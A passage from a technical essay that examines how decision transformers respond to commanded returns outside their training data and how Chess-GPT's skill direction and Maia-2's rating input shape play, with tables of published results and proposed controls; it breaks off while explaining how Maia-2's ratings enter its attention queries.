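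Activation patching could then show how the return command reaches the action. One could run the model on the same history with a low and a high command and copy activations between runs, first only what the latest state token receives directly from the return tokens, then separately the activations at earlier state and action tokens. If the second patch changed the action more, the command would mostly affect the action through intermediate tokens. Holding the attention weights fixed while changing the command would show how much of its effect comes from changing the information the heads retrieve.

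## What happens when the commanded return was never seen in training

Users often command a higher return than any recorded episode earned, hoping that the agent will outplay the agents it learned from. The network learns to predict actions only for returns that occur in the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training doesn't constrain the response to a command far above those returns. That response depends on how the network turns the commanded return into a vector and combines it with the state.

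### Gaps, excessive targets and unreachable remainders

Suppose a robot's recorded episodes each lasted 1,000 steps and earned either 1,000 to 2,000 points or 3,000 to 4,000. A command of 2,500 falls between the two groups, and a command of 6,000 is above the maximum. A command of 3,500 is within the recorded range at the start of an episode, but if the robot still needs all 3,500 points with 100 steps left, it can't earn them, because even the best episodes earned only about 4 points per step.

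A commanded return can fall in a gap between returns seen in training. If 2,500 is in such a gap, a robot could earn it by running at medium speed throughout, or by running fast and then falling over. In Bloom's obstacle task, no behaviour would be correct for the gap between −1 and 0, because no episode can earn a return in that range.

A target that is too high can become unreachable as the episode goes on. If the robot is told to earn 6,000 but earns 4,000, the return token is still 2,000 at the end. That value appeared in training, but no recorded episode had 2,000 points left to earn at its final step. The opposite happened to Tanaka and colleagues' ant robot, whose return-to-go fell far below zero because it kept earning reward after reaching its target.

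*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem. During a long run, the agent's context fills up with its own earlier steps and can become unlike any history in the training data. The method generates candidate actions from different lengths of recent history and keeps those whose history passes a reliability threshold set on recorded data. A separate network then ranks the remaining candidates by estimated future reward. In a maze task, this shortened the longest stretch of unreliable history by a factor of about eight. The method applies to unfamiliar histories in general, including those made unfamiliar by a remaining return that the agent can no longer earn.

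### Did the Seaquest agent outplay its data?

The best-known evidence for extrapolation comes from the original decision transformer paper. Chen and colleagues varied the commanded return over a wide range on four Atari games and four robot tasks, and marked the best training episode on each plot. They reported that the agent could exceed the best training episode in Seaquest when commanded to, and concluded that the model can sometimes extrapolate.

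The main Seaquest result used a commanded return of 1,450, which the paper describes as about five times the dataset's maximum. The best recorded episode therefore scored about 290 points. The agent averaged 1,129, nearly four times as many.

However, the two numbers may be in different units. In Chen and colleagues' released code, the training returns are sums of the rewards stored in the dataset, while the evaluation adds up the game's own points. Lee, Nachum and colleagues trained the Multi-Game Decision Transformer on the same collection of recordings. They plot the episode scores in that collection with clipped rewards, so any gain counts as 1. Their Seaquest axis ends at 300, close to the maximum of 290 that Chen and colleagues' figures imply. A hit in Seaquest is worth at least 20 points, so 290 clipped rewards would correspond to roughly 5,800 points or more. An agent that scored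 1,129 would then be far below the best episode.

The results for plain imitation also suggest a mismatch. The same network without a return token averaged 969 points on Seaquest, more than three times the supposed maximum, and 2,464 on Qbert, where the supposed maximum was about 500. A network that only copies recorded play is very unlikely to average several times the best recorded score.

I think the Seaquest result therefore probably doesn't show an agent playing better than its data, although confirming this would require checking the stored rewards. The agent may still have responded to unfamiliar commands. If the training returns never exceeded 290, a command of 1,450 was far outside their range, and it would have stayed outside for an entire average game, because subtracting the average score of 1,129 leaves 321. If the score kept rising as such commands increased, that would show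 that the network responds to commands beyond the range in its data, even though it doesn't play better than that data.

### Bloom's doubts about extrapolation

A reader of Bloom's study of the obstacle-avoiding agent asked for a mechanistic explanation of the Seaquest result. Bloom replied that an earlier gridworld model had also seemed to extrapolate, and that the app's tool for scanning across returns could help explain why. But Bloom chose not to pursue it, because it wasn't clear the effect was more than a coincidence. Many functions from return to behaviour fit the training data, and for some games the one the network learns may happen to keep giving better results at returns beyond those in the data.

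Bloom would be more interested if a model developed qualitatively different behaviour at commands outside the training range, which seems like the right standard. Suppose a higher command makes an agent less likely to waste steps. A command above the training maximum might remove a few more wasted steps and raise the score, but the network would only be doing more of what it already did. It would be much more surprising if a Seaquest agent began to surface for air when commanded to earn more, even though its training data never showed the submarine surfacing. The network would then have to contain something about how to earn a higher return that it hadn't copied from a demonstrator.

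### What happens to robots told to match an expert

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested excessive target returns more systematically. They compared the decision transformer with RvS, a small MLP that receives only the current state and the average reward it should earn per remaining step. They commanded both models to earn an expert's return on every robot dataset, including those recorded from much weaker agents.

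The table gives some of their results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is expert play. "CWBC" is the remedy they propose.

| Training data | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision transformer | Decision transformer with CWBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
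| Hopper, medium-replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 | 76.9 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, RvS did no better than random play, while the decision transformer did about as well as it does with a lower target. When Chen and colleagues commanded half of an expert's return on HalfCheetah, the decision transformer scored 42.6 on the medium data and 36.6 on the medium-replay data. Doubling that target seems to have made little difference to its score, though the two papers trained their models separately.

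Data quality also affected how RvS handled excessive targets on Walker. It coped with them when trained on the medium or medium-expert data, but its performance dropped quickly past a certain target when trained on the medium-replay data, where most episodes have low returns.

The way RvS receives its target may have made the collapse worse. Take a robot commanded to earn 5,000 points in 1,000 steps that actually earns 4 per step:

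| Steps left | Return still to earn | Average needed per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 500 | 3,000 | 6 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 14 |
| 10 | 1,040 | 104 |

A decision transformer receives the numbers in the middle column, which fall back into the range seen in training. RvS receives those in the last column, so a modest shortfall leads to a command far beyond any in the training data. Nguyen and colleagues don't discuss this effect.

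They attribute the difference to attention instead. The decision transformer has separate tokens for return and state, so its attention layers can ignore an unfamiliar return, whereas an MLP has to process both inputs together. To test this, they merged the return and state of each time step into a single token. The merged model followed the commanded return much more closely, but its performance fell quickly once that return was outside the range of the data.

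This shows that separate tokens matter, but the explanation is incomplete. The training data contain no unfamiliar returns, so training can't have taught the network to ignore only those. One possibility is that the network makes little use of any return, which would fit the weak responses that Tanaka and colleagues found. Unfamiliar returns would then do little harm, but the network would also follow familiar ones poorly. Another possibility is that it barely distinguishes between very large returns.

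### Why very large returns may look alike

In Chen and colleagues' robot models, the return token starts as Rv + b. Here R is the commanded return, v is a learned vector, and b is everything else in the token, including the embedding of the time step. The network then applies layer normalisation (LN), which subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(x) = (x − average of x) / standard deviation of x

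A learned scale and shift follow, but they are the same for every input. Multiplying x by a positive number multiplies the numerator and the denominator equally, so it leaves the result unchanged. For a positive R, one can therefore divide the whole token by R:

LN(Rv + b) = LN(v + b/R)

As R grows, b/R goes to zero and the token approaches LN(v), which doesn't depend on R. For very negative returns, like those at the end of the ant robot's episodes, the token approaches −LN(v).

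How quickly this happens depends on the lengths of b and v. The code divides the robots' returns by 1,000, so a command of 3,600 for Hopper enters the network as 3.6. If b and v are at right angles after their averages are subtracted, the angle between the normalised token and its limit is:

| R, in thousands | b as long as v | b ten times as long as v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 90° |
| 1 | 45° | 84° |
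| 3.6 | 16° | 70° |
| 7.2 | 8° | 54° |
| 36 | 1.6° | 16° |

When b and v are equally long, doubling the command from 3.6 to 7.2 turns the token by only 8°, compared with 45° for the change from 0 to 1. When b is ten times as long as v, the same doubling turns it by 16°, and its direction levels off only at much larger commands. Nobody seems to have published these lengths for a trained model, so it isn't clear which column is more realistic.

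The Atari version applies the tanh function to the return embedding instead. Tanh squeezes each entry into the range from −1 to 1, so large returns again become hard to tell apart. Ignoring the constant that the embedding also adds, an entry with a weight of 0.02 is already above 0.9999 at a return of 290 and barely changes by 1,450. With a weight of 0.002, the entry rises from 0.52 to 0.99 over the same range. Few entries have such small weights at the start of training, because the released code initializes the weights uniformly between −1 and 1. A Seaquest score that rose over this whole range of commands would have to depend on entries whose weights are small after training.

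The same calculation gives another explanation for why Nguyen and colleagues' merged model failed. If that model also normalises its tokens, a very large return makes every merged token approach LN(v), whatever the state, so the agent gradually loses information about its state. With separate tokens, normalisation affects only the return token and leaves the state token intact.

### What happens without normalisation

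Bloom removed layer normalisation from the obstacle-avoiding agent, so its return token keeps growing with the command. Its attention follows a sigmoid curve in R and settles near 0 or 1, but the information that a head copies from the return token has no such limit. With attention A(R) on that token, the return contributes

A(R) × R × (what the head writes for one unit of return)

If A(R) approaches 1, the contribution grows in proportion to the commanded return. Each unit of return adds 1.13 to the return embedding's projection towards forward over right, so if the head passed the embedding on unchanged, a command of 10 would add about 11 logits in favour of stepping forward. If A(R) approaches 0, it falls exponentially, which outweighs the growth of R, so the contribution vanishes and the head ends up attending only to the state token.

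The view determines which of these happens. In front of a ball, a high command probably moves Head 1's attention to the state token, so the agent might still brake when the commanded return is 10. In another view, the same command might outweigh every other input and make the agent almost certain to move forward. An agent without normalisation could therefore look reliable in one test position and behave very strangely in another.

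Other designs lead to other predictions:

| Model | How the return enters | Expected response to ever larger commands |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's obstacle agent | linear, no normalisation | levels off or grows without limit, depending on the view |
| MemoryDT | linear, with layer normalisation before the heads read it | levels off |
| Chen and colleagues' robot models | linear, then layer normalisation | levels off |
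| Chen and colleagues' Atari models | linear, then tanh | levels off |
| Decoupled Decision Transformer | linear scale and shift just before the action | the vector keeps moving in a straight line |

The last row is the design of Wang, Liu and colleagues, which lacks the protection that normalising a separate return token provides.

These predictions are based on the architectures and still need testing. One could keep the history fixed, command 1, 2, 10 and 100 times the dataset's maximum return, and record the normalised return token and the predicted action. In a model with layer normalisation, both should change less and less as the commanded return grows. If the action levels off long before the token does, the network is making little use of the return for some reason other than normalisation.

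Levelling off doesn't guarantee good play, because the limit LN(v) may be unlike any return token from training. The agent would then respond to every excessive command in the same bad way.

### Training a model to handle excessive targets

Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning, has two parts. Trajectory weighting makes episodes with high returns appear more often during training, without discarding the rest. Conservative regularisation takes the best 5% of episodes, adds random amounts to their returns so that they exceed the dataset's maximum, and trains the model to predict the actions recorded in those episodes. The model learns to play like the best recorded agents when the target return is too high.

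For RvS, weighting alone improved play at high targets, but performance still dropped soon after the maximum. Adding the regularisation prevented the drop. Extending the regularisation to half or all of the episodes gave poor results on Walker's medium-replay data, because it taught the model to respond to excessive targets with the actions of weak agents.

The dataset's maximum return isn't always the best command, so the simpler fix of lowering any excessive command to that maximum can fall short. On Walker's medium data, RvS did best at 0.8 times the maximum, while on the other two Walker datasets it did best at the maximum. With both parts of the remedy, RvS matched or beat its best earlier result on all three datasets when simply commanded to earn an expert's return.

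Nguyen and colleagues also argue that their method still allows extrapolation, because on Qbert and Seaquest it earned far more than the best return in the data. They used the same recordings and built on Chen and colleagues' code, so this comparison may have the same problem with units. The improvement over plain RvS doesn't depend on the units of the training data. On Qbert, with a command of five times the maximum, plain RvS scored −0.4 and their method scored 19.1.

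### Sorting returns into fixed buckets

In the Multi-Game Decision Transformer, Lee and colleagues sort returns into buckets from −20 to 100, each with its own learned vector. They count 120 buckets, although their pseudocode lists 121 values. With this design, no command can produce a larger vector than the network was built for. But the order of the buckets isn't built in, so the network has to learn from the data that 81 lies between 80 and 82.

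The buckets don't prevent unfamiliar targets. One network plays 41 games, and a return of 100 may be common in one game and impossible in another. The network has then trained on the vector for 100, but never in the second game. In Seaquest, by contrast, clipped returns go up to about 300. Everything above 100 presumably shares the top bucket, so the network can't distinguish a good game from an excellent one until fewer than 100 rewards remain.

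The agent picks its own target by sampling from its predicted returns, after adding a bonus to each return's logit to favor high values. The bonus rises linearly from 0 at a return of −20 to 10 at a return of 100, but it can't make a nearly impossible return likely. In Freeway, a good score is about 30. If the network assigns a probability of one half to 30 and one in a million to 100, the bonus multiplies the odds of 100 relative to 30 by about 340, but 100 is still less than a thousandth as likely as 30.

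Because the network sets a new target at every step, it can lower the target after missing a reward. A user's fixed command can't adjust for missed rewards, since the program subtracts only the rewards the agent earns. Someone still has to choose the strength of the bonus, and the best target may differ between games. In *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*, Tatematsu and Wachi (2025) calculate a target for each game from the recorded rewards. They report better play across a wide range of Atari games without further training.

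### How luck makes familiar targets fail

A model can play badly even when the commanded return is common in its training data. Suppose the recorded agents chose equally often between a safe action that always earns 60 and a gamble that earns 100 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Ten percent of the episodes earned 100, all of them by gambling, so an ideal model commanded to earn 100 always gambles and averages 20. The same model averages 60 when commanded to earn 60, because it then always plays safe.

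Raising the command from 60 to 100 therefore cuts the average return by two thirds. On a calibration curve, this would look similar to a model failing near the edge of its data. The same problem occurs in Paster and colleagues' gambling task. The economics survey describes it as choosing actions for their best outcomes when the aim is a high average.

Conditioning on a broader outcome can reduce the damage. If the model is trained to copy every episode that earned at least 60, its data includes all the safe choices and a fifth of the gambles. It then plays safe 83% of the time and averages about 53, compared with 40 for plain imitation. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, copying successful episodes is a cautious way to improve a policy when the definition of success matches the goal. The main weakness in that case is that the policy changes too little when actions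 have little influence on success.

Randomness that appears only at test time causes a different problem. In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) added noise to trained robots' actions and compared the decision transformer with conservative Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. With moderate noise and good training data, the two declined by similar amounts. With stronger noise and worse data, conservative Q-learning declined less. The experiment tests how the models cope with disturbances, not whether they copy lucky choices, because the training data contained no episodes that succeeded because of this noise. Such disturbances can leave a decision transformer with a commanded return it can no longer earn.

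### When too few episodes earned the target

Even without luck, a network may have too few examples of a return to learn from. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee of good play weakens as the commanded return becomes rarer among the recorded episodes. Suppose earning the best return takes ten correct choices in a row between two options, and the recorded agents chose at random. On average, only one episode in 1,024 would earn it, and a dataset of 1,000 episodes would have a 38% chance of containing none. Each additional choice would halve the expected number of examples.

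Methods that estimate values depend less on the data containing a complete good episode, because they can combine the good first half of one episode with the good second half of another. This is called stitching. A decision transformer labels the good first half with the low return that followed it, so the model is less likely to repeat those actions when commanded to get a high return. Bhargava and colleagues think this explains their results in a two-dimensional maze, where the decision transformer scored 27.9 with frequent rewards and 6.7 with rare ones, while conservative Q-learning scored 49.6 and 19.9.

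But decision transformers can sometimes stitch. Chen and colleagues trained one on 1,000 random walks through a small network of 20 points, then used it to look for the shortest path to a goal. Of the paths it produced, 15.8% were not part of any recorded walk. In that experiment the model also predicted its own return at each point, favoring shorter paths, so it could choose a target that suited its current position. A user who supplies one number at the start would have to know how short the path could be.

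## The player-skill direction in a chess language model

Unlike a decision transformer, the chess language model Chess-GPT has no numeric input that lets a user request a bad result, and unlike Maia-2, it receives no player ratings. But Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found a direction in its activations that separates strong players' games from weak players' games. Adding this direction made the model win more often, especially in games with a nonsensical opening.

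### A model that sees only the moves

Karvonen trained two versions of Chess-GPT on 16 million games from Lichess, a free chess website. The smaller has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Both have a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They read the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", one character at a time, and learn to predict the next character. They get no separate information about the rules, the board or the players.

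The larger model nevertheless makes legal moves 99.8% of the time, and the smaller one 99.6%. Counting a draw as half a win, the larger model scored 64% and the smaller one 46% against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, a standard chess engine. Karvonen estimates that this setting plays at about 1300 Elo. All 100 games in a random sample had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so the models were not repeating memorised games.

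### Reading a rating from the activations

Lichess records players' ratings, so Karvonen could train linear probes to predict them even though the model never saw them. The first probe estimated White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 Elo points, but the same kind of probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so a guess near the average was rarely far wrong. A 1700 player is also very hard to distinguish from a 1900 player in a single game.

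Karvonen therefore left out the middle of the range and trained a second probe to decide whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. Its accuracy differed much more between trained and untrained networks:

| Network | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers | 88.6% | 70.2% |

The probe on the larger trained model makes less than a third as many errors as the one on its untrained counterpart. Training therefore made the players' strength much easier for a probe to read, though this doesn't show that the model can distinguish players with similar ratings.

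An untrained network may be too weak a baseline, though. Chess-GPT represents the board well enough that other linear probes can identify the contents of 99.6% of squares. By turn 30, the board contains clues about the players' skill. Someone who has lost a queen for nothing is probably weak, and a skill probe could learn this from the model's representation of the board, even if the model never estimated anyone's skill.

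An experiment with Othello, a simpler board game, shows how large this effect can be. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin generated five million games by artificial players that each favoured one of the four corners. Each player chose the legal move nearest its preferred corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. Baldwin trained an 8-layer transformer on these games, then trained probes to identify the preferred corner from its activations. The best probe was right 99% of the time.

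Baldwin then trained the same kind of probe on a model that had learned only from unbiased random games. That model tracked the board, but its training games had no preferred corner for it to learn. Its best probe still reached 93%. Guessing would give 25%, so a probe can achieve more than nine tenths of the improvement over guessing without any representation of player type. The remaining six points suggest that the first model may represent player type, but they are much weaker evidence than 99% appears to be on its own.

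A similar comparison for Chess-GPT would need a model trained on games by players of roughly equal strength. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) uses Karvonen's largest model for comparison and also uses three chess models trained only on players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. None of them was trained on games by the strong players in Karvonen's test. If a rating probe did nearly as well on one of these models as on Chess-GPT, much of the 90.5% accuracy would probably come from the board position.

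### Two ways to build a skill vector

Karvonen built a skill vector in two ways. The first used the rating probe, which has one list of 512 weights that scores the activations for low skill and another that scores them for high skill. Karvonen subtracted the low-skill list from the high-skill list. For the second, which used no probe, Karvonen averaged the activations between turns 25 and 35 separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak average from the strong one.

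The probe's vector and the difference between the averages can point in quite different directions. Suppose that activations from strong and weak games differ by one unit, on average, along each of two axes, but that activations also vary greatly along the first axis for unrelated reasons. A probe will rely mostly on the second axis because it separates strong games from weak ones more reliably. Adding the probe's vector will therefore move the activations mostly along the second axis, while adding the difference between the averages will move them equally along both. If the network uses the first axis to choose its moves, adding the difference between the averages will affect its play more.

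With either vector, the intervention is

x′ = x + αp

where x is the activation vector at some layer, p is the skill vector and α sets the size of the change. A negative α should weaken the model. Karvonen made this change at every character in the game, including the opening, although the vectors came from turns 25 to 35.

If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model makes illegal moves and eventually outputs random characters. Karvonen used only settings that kept more than 98% of moves legal. In the *Mixture of Masters* tests, though, one illegal move loses the game, so a model with a 98% chance of making a legal move each time would lose more than half of its 40-move games this way. A lower win rate might therefore reflect damage to the model as well as weaker chess, depending on how the test treats illegal moves.

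The difference between averages gave the best-known results, with these settings:

| Aim | Model | Layers changed | α | α × number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger play | 8 layers | 4–7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Stronger play | 16 layers | 11–15 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Weaker play | 8 layers | 3–7 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Weaker play | 16 layers | 1–15 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

Karvonen didn't rescale these vectors, so an α of 0.1 moves the activations at one layer by a tenth of the average gap between weak and strong games. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so the last column roughly measures the total change. It is not exact because the vectors differ between layers and later layers respond to earlier changes. By this measure, Karvonen moved the activations by about half the gap to strengthen the models and by the whole gap or more to weaken them.

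### Where to read and where to edit

The rating probe was most accurate at the last layer, and the board probes at layer 6 of the smaller model and layer 12 of the larger. Karvonen suggests that the model computes the board state, some possible moves and the players' strength in parallel, then uses the strength estimate in the final layers to choose among the moves. But the last layer also contains the model's prediction, so a probe there might detect that the model is about to predict a weak move, even if the model has no separate estimate of strength.

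The layer where a probe detects a feature most accurately may also differ from the layer where editing that feature works best. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer chess model on 94 million Lichess games and used probe weights to delete pieces from its internal representation of the board. With the edit, the model gave on average 89% of its probability to moves that would be legal if the piece were gone, compared with 41% without the edit.

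According to the study's January 2026 preprint, probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best at layers 3 to 7. Its explanation is that edits at the earliest layers come before the model has computed the relevant part of the board, and edits at the latest layers come after it has used that information. Karvonen saw a similar pattern in the smaller Chess-GPT, where deleting a piece by editing a single layer worked 85.5% of the time at the best layer and 42.5% at the last.

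The skill vector may behave differently. In the larger model, adding the probe's vector at layers 13 to 15 alone raised the win rate after random openings from 16.7% to 42.2%, almost as high as the best result from any method. This success with only late layers supports Karvonen's idea that player strength affects the choice of move near the end of the network. Adding the vector at one layer at a time would test this more directly.

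### Results against Stockfish

To measure the effect on play, Karvonen ran 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0 in each condition. Some games started normally, and others started with 20 random moves. The table gives the models' win rates, again with draws counted as half. The numbers in brackets are the Elo differences from Stockfish, calculated from each win rate w with the standard formula, 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)).

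| Model and opening | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal | 69.6% (+144) | 72.3% (+167) | 11.9% (−348) |
| 8 layers, normal | 49.6% (−3) | 54.8% (+33) | 5.5% (−494) |
| 16 layers, random | 16.7% (−279) | 43.2% (−48) | 5.9% (−481) |
| 8 layers, random | 15.7% (−292) | 31.3% (−137) | 3.6% (−571) |

Random openings lowered the larger model's rating by 423 Elo points, and the skill vector restored 231 of them. The smaller model lost 289 points and regained 155. In both cases the vector recovered slightly more than half of the loss in Elo and about half of the loss in win rate.

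On normal boards, adding the vector helped only a little, while subtracting it reduced each model's strength by about 490 points. Karvonen attributes this to the average rating in the training games, 1690, being higher than the models' own strength, so a model that imitates the average player is already playing about as well as it can. The size of the changes probably contributed too, since those that weakened the models were roughly two and a half to three times as large as those that strengthened them.

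All of these results came from the best settings found in a non-exhaustive search, and picking the best tends to exaggerate small gains. With 5,000 games, the standard error of a win rate is at most about 0.7 percentage points. If Karvonen had tried 20 settings that made no difference, the best would typically have appeared to gain about 1.2 points by luck. Luck could therefore explain part of the larger model's 2.7-point gain on normal boards, and more of it if the search used fewer games. It can't explain the 26.5-point gain after random openings.

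Karvonen also writes that the difference between averages worked better than the probe's vector in every skill test. The published win rates support this for strengthening the models. After random openings, the difference between averages raised the smaller model's win rate to 31.3%, while the probe's vector raised it to 24.7%. But the probe's vector had the larger effect when weakening the models on normal boards, lowering their win rates to 7.9% and 3.8%, compared with 11.9% and 5.5% for the difference between averages.

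### Why a random opening might lead to weak play

In a March 2024 post, *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, Karvonen attributes the collapse after random openings to accurate prediction. People who open with 20 random moves are probably bad at chess, so the model predicts that they will keep making legal but weak moves.

Random moves could be very strong evidence that a player is weak. Suppose each side has made ten of them, and each one is three times as likely to come from a weak player as from a strong one. If the moves count as independent evidence, they multiply the odds that a given player is weak by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The model should then predict weak play, whatever it predicted at first. Its own weak moves become part of the record and add to this evidence.

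To test the explanation, Karvonen ran the rating probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as low-skill. Subtracting the vector lowered the larger model's performance by 492 Elo points on normal boards but only 202 after random openings, as one would expect if the model was already imitating weaker players there. The model could still get worse because the low-skill group includes all players rated below 1550.

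The improvement from steering is strong evidence that the models can play better in these positions than they normally do. Karvonen added the same vector in every position, so it couldn't have supplied the good move for any particular one. The knowledge needed to find those moves must already have been in the network. The post calls the improvement "very strong evidence" that the models were predicting low-skill play, but the vector may have changed more than their estimate of skill, so the improvement doesn't show why they weren't using that knowledge.

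### The cost of a strange position

Karvonen acknowledges that the intervention restored only about half of the lost performance. The rest might be lost because the model can't handle positions so unlike its training data, or because adding a single vector is too crude to recover all its ability.

In a forum discussion, a commenter suggested a third reason. Random moves might give one side a large advantage by chance and so pull every player's results towards 50%. In that case, 43.2% might already be close to a full recovery. The commenter proposed testing other chess programs from the same kind of start. Karvonen, posting as karvonenadam, ran 5,000 games for each of the following conditions:

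| Stockfish match | Normal opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

These are the stronger engine's win rates, with a margin of about one point either way. Twenty random moves did not bring either rate closer to 50%, so this effect probably doesn't explain why Chess-GPT recovered only half its strength. Karvonen was unsure how to interpret the numbers, partly because the stronger engine always played White and a random position may favour the side that moves first.

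The test also can't distinguish Karvonen's explanation from the simpler one that Chess-GPT plays strange positions badly. Stockfish searches ahead from the current position without using any information about who played the earlier moves, so neither explanation applies to it. Its steady results show only that random openings don't harm every kind of player.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested another chess transformer, which had 270 million parameters. It consistently chose legal moves in positions very different from its training data and found good moves in unfamiliar puzzles. But at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions, it was weaker than engines that search ahead. Unfamiliar positions might therefore weaken Chess-GPT's play even if it inferred nothing about the players,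 though the comparison is imperfect because Chess960 games don't begin with a series of bad moves.

Another of Karvonen's models could help measure this effect. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen also trained models on games between versions of Stockfish, in which a 3200-rated version played White. Such a model has almost no weak White players to imitate. If its play as White also collapsed after 20 random moves, imitation of weak players would be a poor explanation. If it kept most of its strength, the positions themselves would be a less likely cause. The dataset also included a few games between Stockfish and a program that moved at random, and these might make the model unusually robust. Karvonen told the forum that this was the intention, but had not studied the question in depth.

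### Skill or ordinariness

The skill vector may also encode how ordinary a game looks. Strong players tend to follow established openings and reach familiar positions, while weak players leave them sooner. The average difference between their games would then partly reflect how ordinary the games are, and a probe could use this to predict rating.

This would explain the 99.4% without any estimate of skill. The probe can only output "low" or "high", and its training data contained no games with random openings. If it associates unusual positions with low skill, it will label nearly all such games "low". Baldwin also ran probes on games unlike their training data, using Othello games in which no player preferred a corner. The outputs of those probes varied as the games went on. The Chess-GPT result is much more consistent, which shows that random openings push the model's activations in a consistent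 direction, but that direction might represent how ordinary a position is.

The steering results could also be explained by how ordinary a game looks to the model. Random openings may push the activations outside the range that later layers handle well, and adding the vector may move them back towards it. This would improve play a lot after a random opening but only slightly in a normal game, which is what Karvonen found.

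A strange opening can also affect a language model's prediction without implying that the players are weak. Carlini gave a model the first moves of the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move. The model replied with the same terrible move for Black. Carlini guesses that people often respond this way because the game isn't serious. He mentions that the grandmasters Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once did so. Chess-GPT might likewise respond to the type of game rather than to the players' ability.

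Baldwin's steering attempts show that a vector can carry several things at once, even when the experimenter knows which variable it should contain. Adding the probe's direction for another corner could change the model's most likely move, but the model still gave the original corner's move a higher probability than the other legal moves. Baldwin couldn't reverse the model's preference from one corner to the opposite one. Stronger changes made the model spread its probability over both legal and illegal moves.

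The intervention also immediately disturbed the model's representation of the board, which later layers gradually repaired. This makes sense because a player who prefers a corner ends up with many pieces there, so the preference and the piece positions nearly always occur together in training. Chess-GPT's skill vector could disturb its board representation in the same way. Adding the vector can't do serious harm, since play improves, but some of the large losses after subtracting it might come from a damaged board representation. Running the board probes during steering would show whether they do.

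### Controls that could separate the explanations

A common control is to add a random vector of the same length as the one being tested. Davis and colleagues found that this left their model's top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, while the vector for deleting a piece left it unchanged only 0.05% of the time. A similar result for Chess-GPT would show that the vector's direction matters, but not that it represents skill, because a vector for ordinariness would produce the same result.

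A stricter control uses a direction for a closely related concept. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies how a chess transformer represents pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king to attack. Changing the activations along the pin direction altered the model's estimate of the position's value. But a change of the same size had a larger effect along the direction for a broader concept, a king lined up with an enemy piece that attacks in straight lines. The two directions were almost at right angles, so the larger effect wasn't just due to overlap with the pin direction.

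The corresponding control for Chess-GPT would be an ordinariness vector, n. One could take games by players of equal rating and subtract the average activation in games that leave standard openings early from the average in games that follow them for longer. The part of the skill vector p that doesn't point along n is

p′ = p − (p·n / n·n) n

The models could then play from random openings with p, n or p′ added, each scaled to the same length. If n restored as much strength as p, and p′ restored little, p probably worked by making the game look ordinary. If p′ restored nearly as much strength as p, and n restored little, Karvonen's explanation would be much more convincing.

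Win rates can't distinguish a model that plays like a weak player from one that is merely damaged, because both lose more often. A better test would measure how well the model predicts the moves of real players with known ratings. If subtracting the vector lowers Chess-GPT's estimate of the players' skill, the model should get worse at predicting strong players' moves but no worse, and possibly better, at predicting weak players' moves. Adding the vector should do the opposite. If subtraction only damages the model, its predictions should get worse for both groups. The contrast would probably be clearest early in the game, before the moves have revealed much about the players' skill.

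## Whether a chess model told to play like a beginner still represents what it overlooks

Karvonen had to search Chess-GPT's activations for the skill direction described in *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, but researchers can change Maia-2's rating input directly. In some positions, Maia-2 blunders at a low rating but finds the best move at a high one. For these positions, researchers can check whether Maia-2's activations at the low rating still contain the information needed to avoid the blunder.

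### How a rating enters Maia-2

Maia-2 takes the current position and the players' ratings as input, but not the moves that led to the position. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model combines the two inputs.

Maia-2 first uses a convolutional network to turn the board into eight feature maps, each with a value for every square. It converts each map into a token, so each token represents a learned feature of the whole board rather than a single square or move. Two transformer blocks process the eight tokens. Maia-2 then averages them, and a final linear layer, the policy head, gives each move a logit. Maia-2 uses the same policy head for all ratings.

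The ratings enter only through the attention queries. Maia-2 joins the learned vectors for the two players' skill conditions and applies a learned linear map, which gives each attention head a vector s to add to every token's query. If q is the original query of token i and k is the key of token j, the score that determines how much i reads from j becomes, before scaling,

(q + s) · k = q · k + s · k

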